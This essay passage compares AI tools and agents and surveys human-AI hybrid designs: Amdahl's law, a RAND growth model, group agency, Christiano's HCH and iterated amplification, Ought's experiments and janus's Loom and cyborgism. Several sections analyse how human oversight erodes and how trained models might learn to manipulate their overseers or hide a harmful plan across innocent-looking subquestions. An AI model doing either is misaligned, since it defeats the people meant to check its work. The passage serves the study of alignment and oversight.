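A person can also keep carrying out a task but no longer make the decisions. People ask for directions in order to follow them, and Gwern calls drivers who do so "appendages" of the tool. A driver who takes each turn as the phone announces it drives the whole route without choosing any of it, so for route choice the driver is a component. But the driver chose the destination and can turn round on seeing a flooded road, so someone can be a component in one respect without being one in every respect.

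A weakness of Karnofsky's proposal is that it separates tools from agents by who acts, even if that person isn't making the decision. Google Maps doesn't distinguish between a driver who studies three routes and picks one and a driver who follows the first suggestion. Both drive the car themselves, but only the first decides which route to take.

Even careful drivers may not be enough for the traffic of a whole city. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a network gets slower for everyone because each driver takes the fastest route available. In a textbook version, 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

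The town then opens a short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Each driver gains by taking it, until all 4,000 are on both narrow roads and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can shorten the trip by switching alone, since replacing one narrow road with a wide one would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The drivers' individually sensible decisions have together produced a traffic jam that none of them chose.

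A navigation program could restore the 65-minute trip by sending half the drivers along each old route and nobody over the link. But any driver who then looked for a faster route would find that taking the link cut the trip to about 40 minutes. The plan works only if drivers follow directions without checking, or accept a slower trip for everyone's sake, so in this case the program steers traffic better when drivers decide less.

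Gwern goes further and suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent". Google earns money when people use the app, and Gwern assumes that it constantly tests variants on users to increase that use. If so, the service adapts to its effects on people even though its designers meant it as a tool. The agent would then be the app together with Google's testing process, much as the thermostat formed an agent only with its designer. A copy of the app that nobody updated would keep ranking routes by the same rule.

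### Ten minutes of every hour

Gwern's essay gives two reasons why agents will displace tools, one economic and one about intelligence. The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

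Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, with 50 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human work. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its part takes 5 minutes and the whole task takes 15, so the task runs four times faster. However fast the machine gets, the person still takes 10 minutes, so the task can never run more than six times faster.

| Machine's speed | Machine's minutes | Person's minutes | Total minutes | Speed of the whole | Further gain if the person's part disappears |
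|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 10 | 60 | 1× | 1.2× |
| 10× | 5 | 10 | 15 | 4× | 3× |
| 100× | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 5.7× | 21× |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6× | Unlimited |

The last column shows why the pressure on the person grows. At first, removing the person makes the task only 1.2 times faster. Once the machine is 100 times faster, removing the person makes the task 21 times faster, even though the person works at the same speed as before. A company might then accept a machine that does the person's part worse. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a person who accounts for half the delay in each decision would prevent the firm from trading more than twice as fast.

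Trading is an extreme case because a late decision is worth little. In an accounts office, payments can wait overnight, and ten clerks can release ten times as many as one, though no single payment goes out sooner. Amdahl's law also includes the time a person takes but not the value of that time, and ten minutes that prevent a ruinous payment may be the most useful part of the hour.

The person's share of the work may be hard to shrink gradually. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to work with AI, using a simplified model in which some fraction of a task's decisions is new to the machine and needs human judgement. People also have to specify the work, check it and correct errors, which takes longer for larger tasks. In this model, human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant, with nothing in between. A better machine may therefore leave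 a person with less to do per task, but the work will grow again with larger tasks unless the need for judgement disappears.

Gwern extends the argument from speed to errors. As machines improve, people correct fewer of the machines' mistakes and spoil more of their good decisions, as eventually happened in chess teams of people and computers. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Tallinn had made a similar point in 2011, warning that rival groups would want to cut the time their machines spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of such a powerful tool would probably win anyway.

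### Does acting make a machine smarter?

Gwern's argument from intelligence is more ambitious. It claims that agents will also be better at the tool's own job of giving good answers, because choosing actions helps a system to learn. For example, a record of random robot arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, so a system that only studied the record would learn little about gripping. It can gradually learn to grip if it tries its best guess, sees what happens and adjusts. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but playing against itself took it from professional to superhuman level.

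Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

However, many of the actions the essay discusses happen inside the machine. A neural network may choose which part of an image to examine, how long to compute or which examples to train on, and none of this requires permission to act in the outside world. AlphaGo played its practice games on computers, and a program trained the same way could still recommend moves to a person. The argument is strongest where learning requires real experiments, as with the robot arm, because each approval then slows the learning as well as the work.

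The computer scientist Boaz Barak questions how much of a machine's intelligence comes from acting. Barak sees tools and agents as suited to different tasks more than as alternatives to each other. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people need not always be in the loop, but argues that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a large model to make predictions from fixed data. Barak described GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, as a predictor, which took 99.9 per cent of the computation, plus a light "adapter" that made it a useful chatbot.

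Even if Barak is right, that gives only limited support to keeping AI a tool. If a small addition can make a predictor useful as a chatbot, another may make it act, as with Tallinn's master program. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also argued against viewing advanced AI as a single rational agent and proposed a wide range of AI services instead. Gwern lists this work as the opposing economic case, in which specialised tools outcompete agents despite the benefits of agency.

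### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates what an economy might give up by keeping AI a tool. It compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10 and 90 per cent more productive but never works alone. In Agent World, companies can turn computing hardware into AI workers, each as productive as one to ten people, and AI also does research by itself.

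Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Tool World grew by an average of 2.0 per cent a year, barely more than the 1.8 per cent without further AI, while Agent World grew by 5.8 per cent. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average considerably. At Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6 per cent, its output would be only about two-thirds larger than Tool World's.

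Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as limited by the size of the human population. This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy, with human researchers as the part that cannot speed up. The model estimates the effect of that limit but doesn't test whether the limit is real. It also assumes that AI agents are safe and can replace people perfectly. Sytsma notes that studies of existing AI suggest people and machines complement each other, which fits Tool World better.

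In the model, growth improves only marginally when AI agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and the largest gains come above 90 per cent. If that is right, an economy of human-AI hybrids would have a strong incentive to keep removing people. But these thresholds depend on how the model treats the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and on the assumption that AI agents can take over research completely.

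Even under assumptions this favourable to agents, Tool World would be as good as the alternative if its safety and other benefits outside the model were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current economic output. The lower figure applies to the most cautious planner, who gives less weight to a small chance of enormous growth. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative risks catastrophe, though the calculation leaves out everything after 2045.

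### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Later in 2012, Karnofsky wrote that he and Yudkowsky differed largely in their intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew. He still expected the tool approach to be the faster way to a capable AGI. By 2016 he had changed his mind about much of this, as he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). He had once guessed that the distinction between tools and agents explained why experts seemed unconcerned about AI risk. A longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, says that he then saw no AI researchers making that argument. He had also come to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He didn't dismiss the tool approach, but he thought it more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

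Ten years on, the revised view looks better than the original. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. Gwern's prediction that people would choose agents has also held up. Tools remain common, but they are no longer the default expectation for AI's future.

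But people at OpenAI still set research priorities, evaluate results and decide whether to scale up or pause systems, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*. These are the kind of decisions Karnofsky wanted people to keep, but they concern whole projects rather than single actions. Under Amdahl's law, these decisions will limit the pace of research more as the agents get faster. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher that generates its own questions and runs experiments with less supervision.

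Neither side's forecast quite matches how these agents came about. Gwern had stressed learning by acting, and had thought it mostly theoretical that a tool might contain agent-like behaviour, but later remarked on how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Karnofsky was right that programmers can often separate working out an action from executing it. A developer can have the same model either describe a change to a program or make it. But this separation protects people only as long as developers maintain it, and they can easily stop.

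Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In 2012, Karnofsky also responded to the prospect of a race by seeking to restrain the builders. He wanted security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

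## Agents made of people: committees and Christiano's HCH

The drivers in the Braess's paradox example produced a traffic jam that none of them wanted, but the jam was a side effect rather than an aim. It is harder to call what committees, courts and companies do a side effect, because these groups make decisions, give reasons for them and act on them. If such a group can have aims that none of its members has, then a system made of well-meaning people is not guaranteed to do what they want.

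### Three judges and a contract

*Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* describes three judges who must decide by majority whether a defendant broke a contract. The law tells them to find a breach if the contract obliged the defendant not to do something and the defendant did it anyway. Suppose they vote like this:

| | Was there an obligation? | Did the defendant do it? | Was there a breach? |
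|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The defendant wins if the court votes on the conclusion, but loses if it votes on the premises and applies the law to the result. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, points out that the ideal of debating reasons before deciding does not settle which method a group should use.

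In a starker case, three employees consider giving up part of their pay to fund a workplace safety measure. Each will support the plan only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One employee doubts the danger, another doubts the measure and the third cannot afford the loss of pay. All three therefore oppose the plan, yet each criterion has a two-to-one majority. As Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) explains, if the group votes on each criterion separately, it will adopt a plan that every member opposes.

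No voting rule removes the problem. Philip Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that no rule can do four things at once: accept any combination of consistent individual views, give each member equal weight, decide every proposition in the same way using only the votes on that proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. In their account, an agent needs goals, a picture of the world, and the ability to use that picture to pursue its goals. A group that has to keep its promises and explain itself over the years must keep its judgements consistent, so it must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Its views still depend entirely on what its members think and do, but an outsider cannot work out the group's views by polling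 the members on one issue at a time.

The employees' group even responds to consequences roughly as the causal test for agents requires. If the safety measure turned out to be useless, all three would vote against that criterion and the group would drop the plan. So the group's decision depends on what the plan would achieve, even though no member supports the plan.

It is less clear that this requires a group mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the dilemma, using courts, and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the dilemma is a lesson about designing institutions, and suggests that the rationality people expect of individuals differs from what they expect of majority voting. Members may also vote strategically. Judge B, who believes the defendant did nothing wrong, could falsely vote that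 there was no obligation. That premise would then fail by two to one, and B would get the verdict B wanted. It would be a mistake to take the court's finding on the obligation as its sincere opinion, because the finding would result from B's strategic vote.

These objections count against treating every vote as a belief. They don't affect the practical point, because the employees lose their pay whether or not their group has a mind.

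### Companies and machines

List (2021) compares groups with AI systems because both can be goal-directed, non-human agents that change the social world. He asks whether people are always responsible for what such agents do, or whether the agents could bear responsibility themselves. He tentatively answers that some AI systems, like some corporations, might qualify as responsible moral agents. He considers a stronger moral status for AI only if such systems became conscious, which he calls very hypothetical.

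The comparison has consequences for regulation. If an AI system acts on its own and no person is to blame for the result, nobody is responsible. List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed in advance to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to both options. It argues that building a moral machine is too technically demanding to require, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability plausibly closes the responsibility gap only where there are already separate reasons to hold a group responsible.

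The reply is strongest on that last point. A company can pay damages because the law lets it own property, gives it officers and holds it responsible for its actions. None of this is true of a payment program, so calling it an agent does not tell a wronged supplier whom to sue. Groups that contain both people and machines do not fully match either model. The Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 Oxford conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group can be blameworthy.

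### The man who follows the rules

The judges and employees at least understand what they are voting on, whereas the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who does not understand the messages he answers. The man, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and receives slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He follows a rulebook that tells him which characters to send back, and people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's conclusion that if the man does not come to understand Chinese by running the program, no computer does so merely by running it.

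The best-known answer, the "systems reply", holds that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word.

Both sides agree that the man doesn't know what the conversation is about, which is what matters for hybrid systems. He could be helping to order a meal without any say in the choice of dish, or helping to arrange a robbery without any malice. He could stop the process by putting down his pencil, but he can't know when he should, so he is a component whose good character has no effect on what the system does.

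### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to build something very capable out of people without losing their judgement along the way. In 2016 he described an imaginary arrangement called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The name contains itself because the arrangement does too:

1. A person, whom Christiano calls Hugh, receives a question and a limited time to answer it.
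2. Hugh can answer directly or put smaller questions to a machine.
3. The machine answers each of them exactly as Hugh would if he had been asked that question and had the same machine to consult.
4. Each smaller question therefore goes, in effect, to another Hugh, who can split it again.
5. When a question is simple enough, a Hugh answers it unaided. The answers travel back up, and each Hugh combines the ones he receives.

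The process works only if each Hugh passes on questions smaller than the one he was given. A Hugh who passes on his question unchanged creates an endless chain of Hughs, none of whom does any work on it. If the questions form a loop, more than one set of answers may fit the definition, and some of those could be bad.

If each Hugh works for one day and asks ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains 1,111,111,111 Hughs, who together do about three million years of work. In an early discussion of the idea, one participant guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. Nobody could run a tree this size with real people. Christiano meant HCH as a precise definition of what a person would conclude after far more thought than one life allows, and a trained model might approximate it.

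### A tram or a busway

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) outlines how people could break a choice between two designs for a public transport system into smaller questions. The table follows part of that outline two levels down from the original question, using invented figures.

| Level | Question | Answer sent up |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Should the city build the tram or the busway? | The busway |
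| 1 | How many trips a day would each carry? | Tram 50,000, busway 30,000 |
| 1 | What would each cost? | Tram £460 million, busway £160 million |
| 2, under cost | What have tram lines of this length cost elsewhere? | £400 million |
| 2, under cost | What does this tram line need that those did not? | A bridge, for £60 million |
| 2, under cost | What have similar busways cost? | £160 million |

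The Hugh at the top learns that the tram would carry 20,000 more trips a day for an extra £300 million, or £15,000 for each additional daily trip. He himself makes the value judgement about whether that is too much. This is how the tree's aims are supposed to come from its people.

But the Hugh who prices the bridge may not know that the city is choosing between a tram and a busway. If the tram lines elsewhere were built through open fields, and this one must go through a medieval centre, the £400 million is far too low. The Hugh at the top sees only a total and has no particular reason to doubt it. He could ask someone to look for risks, as the original outline suggests, but he would have to think of it.

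### From the tree to a trained model

HCH only answers questions, but Christiano had already proposed in 2014 "approval-directed" agents that take actions. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, instead of playing the move most likely to win, as a goal-directed program does, it would play the move its overseer would consider best, even if a stronger player would see a better one.

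The design limits the agent to what looks good to both parties, but Christiano expected mistakes to be milder. Careless ratings from an overseer would produce a lacklustre agent, whereas a wrongly specified goal might produce one that worked against its users. The overseer steers the agent, which would respond to a change in an action's effects only once it expected the overseer's ratings to change.

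The overseer still has to choose ratings carefully. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating rises to just over 0.995 and the agent takes it.

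An overseer also has to judge what the agent proposes, which gets harder as the agent improves. Christiano's answer was to make the overseer more capable as the agent improves, using a training method called iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei start with a person and an untrained model. The person splits questions and passes the pieces to copies of the model, whose answers are useless at first, so the person effectively answers alone. The model learns to imitate the results and can soon handle simple questions. The person can then rely on it for those and answer slightly harder ones, which the model also learns to answer. With each round, the model comes closer to imitating a deeper tree of people.

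To save the person's time, a second model learns how the person splits questions and combines answers, and produces most of the training examples. After training, the main model answers questions by itself and need not follow the person's steps. The tree is therefore a stepping stone in the "later" sense. The people in iterated amplification help train a model that will replace them, while paid workers inside an AI service keep it running from day to day.

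Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. In another, the system had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To find its position after eight shuffles, the system can split the question in two, first finding its position after four and then finding where four more would take it from there. The method learned all five puzzles almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

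However, no person took part. A fixed program split the puzzles, which programmers already knew how to split. The experiment showed that a model can learn from such a tree without anybody supplying the final answers. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it did not show that people can divide up real problems.

### Ten minutes each

That assumption is called the factored cognition hypothesis. It holds that people can solve complex intellectual problems by breaking them into small, self-contained pieces, each of which someone can solve without knowing what the whole is for. Ought, a research non-profit, set out to test it.

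In late 2018, Ought ran a relay in which each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. The players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending all ten minutes reading it. Players did better when someone had left them a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that they could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

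A second experiment, by Ought (2020), resembled the tree more closely. It tested whether people who each saw only one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the case. Judges then rated single steps without seeing the review or the other steps, and the group accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

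| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a two-level argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The group could catch some bad arguments, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims. Even these figures are flattering, because Ought chose how to combine the ratings after seeing the results. With other reasonable settings, accuracy on the two-level arguments fell to 59 or 55 per cent, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51. The results also did not establish that two levels work better than one, although the case for HCH depends on deeper trees doing better.

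The judges' mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations from Ebert's review called them "kids" and "brats", by which he meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell, since one of the characters had finished college, but the evidence was scattered and no short quotation showed that they were adults. A judge could therefore assess their own step sensibly and still contribute to a wrong verdict.

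Sceptics thought that experience in offices had already shown that dividing up work does badly. A business owner who knows contract law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer who have to explain things to each other. On engineering teams, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, but nobody will notice this if each person knows only one part. Supporters replied that copies of one person would have no office politics and could spend a long time perfecting a shared way of working. One supporter had predicted the relay's poor results and thought that half an hour each would have gone better. Ten minutes each was a severe test, so the relay is better evidence about very short shifts than about dividing up work in general.

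### Aims that nobody in the tree can see

*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection, which applies even if the tree solves problems that none of its members could follow. Christiano had described people who work for a single day and pass messages to one another with no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that if the whole understands something its members don't, their good intentions cannot guide how it uses that understanding, just as the man in Searle's room cannot order the dish he likes.

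His test case was a technique for training neural networks that requires advanced calculus. He asked how people who could learn only algebra in their one day would invent this technique, unless they were following the steps of a smarter program without understanding them. In that case, they couldn't tell whether the program was using the technique for good or harmful purposes, and permission to depart from the rules would not help them.

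Christiano agreed that good parts do not automatically make a good whole, but he argued that bad aims must come from some process in the system that selects for the wrong results. He hoped to start with people or models that contained no such process, combine them in ways that added none, and repeat. He conceded that "we're back to square one" if well-meaning members set up a harmful search for solutions.

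A harmful selection process could arise without anyone setting it up, even if every member is honest and doing his best. Suppose a Hugh far down the tree abandons his question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some alarming argument. If the argument is gripping, the Hugh above him passes it on, and so does the next. In a tree with a billion members, a few such messages are likely, and the most gripping will travel furthest up the tree, whether or not they are true.

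This is a serious bias, but it is not yet an aim. If readers became harder to alarm and easier to flatter, different messages would reach the top, but no Hugh would have changed how he writes to get through. If training rewarded the messages that readers approved of, however, the writers would learn whatever worked on the readers. The 2018 models only imitated the tree's answers, but for many important uses Christiano and colleagues expected to turn the tree's judgements into a reward and train a model to maximise it. Christiano's reply is therefore more convincing for pure imitation than for the version he and his colleagues thought they would need.

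Unlike the man in the room, members of the tree read every message in a language they understand, so a Hugh who received a question about disabling a city's power supply could refuse to answer it. But a harmful plan could reach him as a dozen innocent-looking questions about transformers and repair times. Dividing the work into smaller pieces makes each step easier to check, but it also makes it harder for him to see the plan's purpose and object to it.

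### What became of the programme

Christiano hoped that experiments would resolve part of the dispute, and proposed finding simple tasks where his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed. The experiments that followed were too small to settle it. By 2022 Christiano had turned to more theoretical research. Ought moved from testing groups of people to building Elicit, an AI assistant for researchers, and argued that developers should supervise the steps a system takes to reach an answer instead of rewarding only the result.

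Amplification survived as part of other plans for safe AI, usually combined with tools for inspecting what a model has learned. The strongest language models gained their abilities by predicting text and then learning from rewards, without a tree of human decisions to imitate. But AI agents now routinely split tasks and hand the pieces to other agents, as in the chains of subgoals that Miehling and colleagues describe. These chains are structured like Christiano's tree, except that machines do most of the work he assigned to people.

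## Loom and cyborgism: a design in which only the person steers

Each person in Christiano's tree answers one small question and never sees the rest of the tree. Loom, a program for writing with a language model, also builds a tree, but one person can see all of it and decides how it grows.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same opening can continue in many ways. A chat program normally shows one continuation, while Loom generates several and keeps them as branches. The user can continue any branch, return to an earlier point, rewrite a passage or delete a branch.

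Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe an early version that used GPT-3. Their five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it, and three reported a creative freedom they had never imagined. This is thin evidence, with no comparison to other ways of writing. More usefully, they found that when the interface made it easy to generate text but hard to change it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output. They therefore worked on easier editing, notes kept outside the tree, and ways to join two branches, which the model could not do by itself.

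### Steering by selection

A researcher who writes under the name janus created Loom. In an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), a post written with the AI safety researcher Nicholas Kees Dupuis, janus describes using it. janus usually writes very little, perhaps half a sentence or a single word, and most of the work is selection. janus generates anything from a few continuations to more than a hundred, picks one, and usually branches again within a paragraph. The largest resulting tree has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch is about 300 pages.

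janus found it possible to "steer the text anywhere I wished without having to write a word", but only a few things at a time. Some invented figures show why. Suppose a writer wants the next passage to have a certain feature, such as a change of narrator, and one in ten continuations has it. The table gives the chance that at least one continuation will do, and how that chance falls if the writer also wants a second or third feature, each equally rare and unrelated to the others.

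| Features wanted at once | 5 continuations | 20 continuations | 100 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Two | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| Three | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A patient writer can get round this by asking for one feature now and another a paragraph later. Small choices add up quickly, since choosing among eight continuations ten times picks out one path from about a billion. However, selection can't produce a feature that the model never offers, so the writer has to type it.

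### A ball on uneven ground

Dupuis and janus turned this way of working into a proposal for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand more and more of that research to automated assistants. Dupuis and janus feared that making good assistants would mean making agents, and that powerful agents would eventually take control of the future away from people. They wanted to get as much useful work as possible out of language models without bringing that outcome closer.

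Their plan depends on base models, which are trained only to predict text and not yet tuned to follow instructions. Dupuis and janus call such a model a simulator. It continues a document in a way that fits its training data, without aiming for any particular outcome. If the document opens with a question, a correct answer is only one of many plausible continuations. Base models also lose coherence over long texts, have no access to the current date unless the text mentions it, and behave erratically.

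A company building a research assistant would try to fix all this. Dupuis and janus see the fixes as the "missing pieces" of a dangerous agent and want a person to supply those pieces instead. The person remembers the purpose, knows the date and discards the nonsense, while the model contributes broad knowledge, speed and variety. Erratic output is a serious fault in a product for millions of customers, but it suits a researcher who needs one good idea and can discard many bad ones.

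They call this combination a cyborg. Its defining feature is that "the human is the only one steering", which is stricter than requiring the human to be the more powerful of the two. They compare prompting a base model to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball follows the laws of physics and has no goal, but its path gets harder to predict the further it rolls. A Loom user therefore lets the model generate a short stretch of text, looks at where it is heading and prompts it again.

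The causal test for agents gives some support to this division of roles. As one commenter on *Cyborgism* noted, a base model's predictions during training never affect the text it receives next. Training therefore does not adapt the model to the effects of its output, whereas the person chooses branches for their effects. Dupuis and janus accept in a footnote that the person and the AI together function as an agent, and they hope to stop this hybrid from leading to an agent that needs no person.

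They contrast the cyborg with a genie, an AI that carries out an order and then waits for the next. If a user tells a genie to write and send an angry letter to the coal industry, it does both. The user has chosen the task, but the genie chooses the recipient, the arguments and any threats. If a threat appeared in the third sentence, a Loom user would see it and could cut the branch there.

An oracle, which only answers questions, doesn't satisfy them either. To answer well, it must keep to the question and the facts and break the question into parts, which are skills an agent also needs. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the subject by Dupuis and two pseudonymous colleagues, warns that an oracle might "smuggle in" some features of an agent. This standard is much stricter than Karnofsky's. His tool could search for the best action as long as it only reported the result,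 but Dupuis and janus regard work on that kind of search as a step towards dangerous agents, even if a person decides whether to act on the result.

### The missile that aims itself

*Cyborgism* is unusually frank about how the plan could fail. One difficulty is that usefulness and agency tend to increase together, although a more accurate Wikipedia is more useful without being any more of an agent. A missile, for example, can be made more accurate with a better shape and finer control of the launch angle, but only up to a point, because nobody can predict the wind perfectly. Adding a computer that corrects the missile's course towards the target makes it much more useful by handing over a little of the aiming, and the designer can then continue to hand over more.

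Loom could develop in the same way. A writer tired of reading twenty continuations might have the program rank them, then hide the worst, then continue the best one until it reaches a difficult choice. Each change would save time and move some of the steering from the writer to the program.

Dupuis and janus also argue that a system can be an agent even if it needs permission to act. Its designer may have clever reasons why it isn't one, but if it does the sort of things agents do, they write, the designer has probably built an agent "in some novel way". The guided missile, for example, waits for somebody to launch it but then makes all the corrections itself.

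Their other worry is that even if the person really is the only source of agency, it will always be tempting to collect data on what the person does and automate it. Loom makes such data easy to collect because it saves its trees as files, according to socketteer's documentation in *loom*. A saved tree can show which continuation the writer developed and which ones the writer left alone, and developers could use these comparisons to train a model to make the choices instead.

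Dupuis and janus partly give in to this temptation themselves. They suggest using data from cyborgs to tune models to be more "in sync" with their users, and janus lists training on personal interaction data among the most valuable next steps. A footnote warns that careless tuning could make the model more agentic, but the post gives no test for telling careful tuning from careless. This seems a more immediate danger than the missile, because a missile designer has to decide to install a guidance computer, while Loom users produce training data just by working.

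Dupuis and janus worried most that any tool that speeds up alignment research might also speed up the work of people building more powerful AI. This danger has little to do with who steers. They considered avoiding public demonstrations and making the tools hard to use without training, but expected these barriers to weaken as the tools proved useful. They wrote that they should be ready to shut the project down if the risk grew too great.

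They also admitted that the benefits might be small, since most of the evidence was anecdotal. janus reported that GPT-3 had been too weak to help much directly with alignment research. Through hours of using it, janus had mainly learned how such models behave. For example, janus and other heavy users knew by 2020 that a model does better when it writes out its reasoning, about two years before this became widely known.

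### Does the person stay in control?

In the comments on *Cyborgism*, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger objected that nobody knows how to say whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of, which he considered the most fundamental objection. Dupuis replied that an answer "seems critical", since the whole point was to work out how to build systems in which the person remains fully in control. The reply is reasonable, but it makes a criterion for human control a research goal. The post also lists a formal account of agency as work still to do, and concedes a "significant risk" of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency.

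Krueger thought that if someone became a cyborg without understanding the process, the person might be in control, the machine might be, or the result might be somewhere in between. He thought only the first was likely to be safe enough. Another participant expected failure to look less like a struggle between person and machine and more like the pair developing goals that neither had before. Groups of people can already do something similar, as when three employees jointly adopt a plan that each of them opposes. But the same participant thought this problem was in one respect easier to manage than a misaligned autonomous AI, because by Amdahl's law the person's speed limits how fast the pair can do harm as well as research. A critic who cited the same law doubted that cyborgs would speed up research by even 50 per cent.

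A more sympathetic commenter thought that "the human is doing the steering" captured something important but was not always true. The model determines the direction within each passage, and the person acts only between passages. Even if a base model has no goals of its own, it can write several sentences in the voice of a character who does. If that character is a persuasive salesman, the passage may lead the story, and perhaps the writer, towards a purchase.

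Continuations can also share a bias. One commenter was wary of using a model that would write "Men are doctors; women are nurses" without being asked to play a role. If all twenty continuations make the nurse a woman, choosing among them won't change that, and the writer may not notice because the screen shows no alternative.

*Cyborgism* argues that a base model doesn't deliberately steer, because it never makes a less accurate prediction in order to bring about some result. This is a good reason to say that only the person has a goal for the text as a whole. But the model's predictions can still change the text's direction, and the person can correct only the changes they notice. A writer who misses them all may end up with a text very different from the one they intended.

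Some users found it hard to tell their own contributions from the model's. A commenter called Flipnash described a state with no barrier between one's thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops feeling the controller and becomes the character in a game. janus had also experienced this and had designed interfaces to encourage it, believing that a good interface should be "invisible". Seeing several branches at once gave janus some protection, since it showed that each sentence was one of many the model might have written. An invisible interface makes steering quicker, but it also makes it harder for users to notice whether they or the model are steering.

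### Otto's notebook

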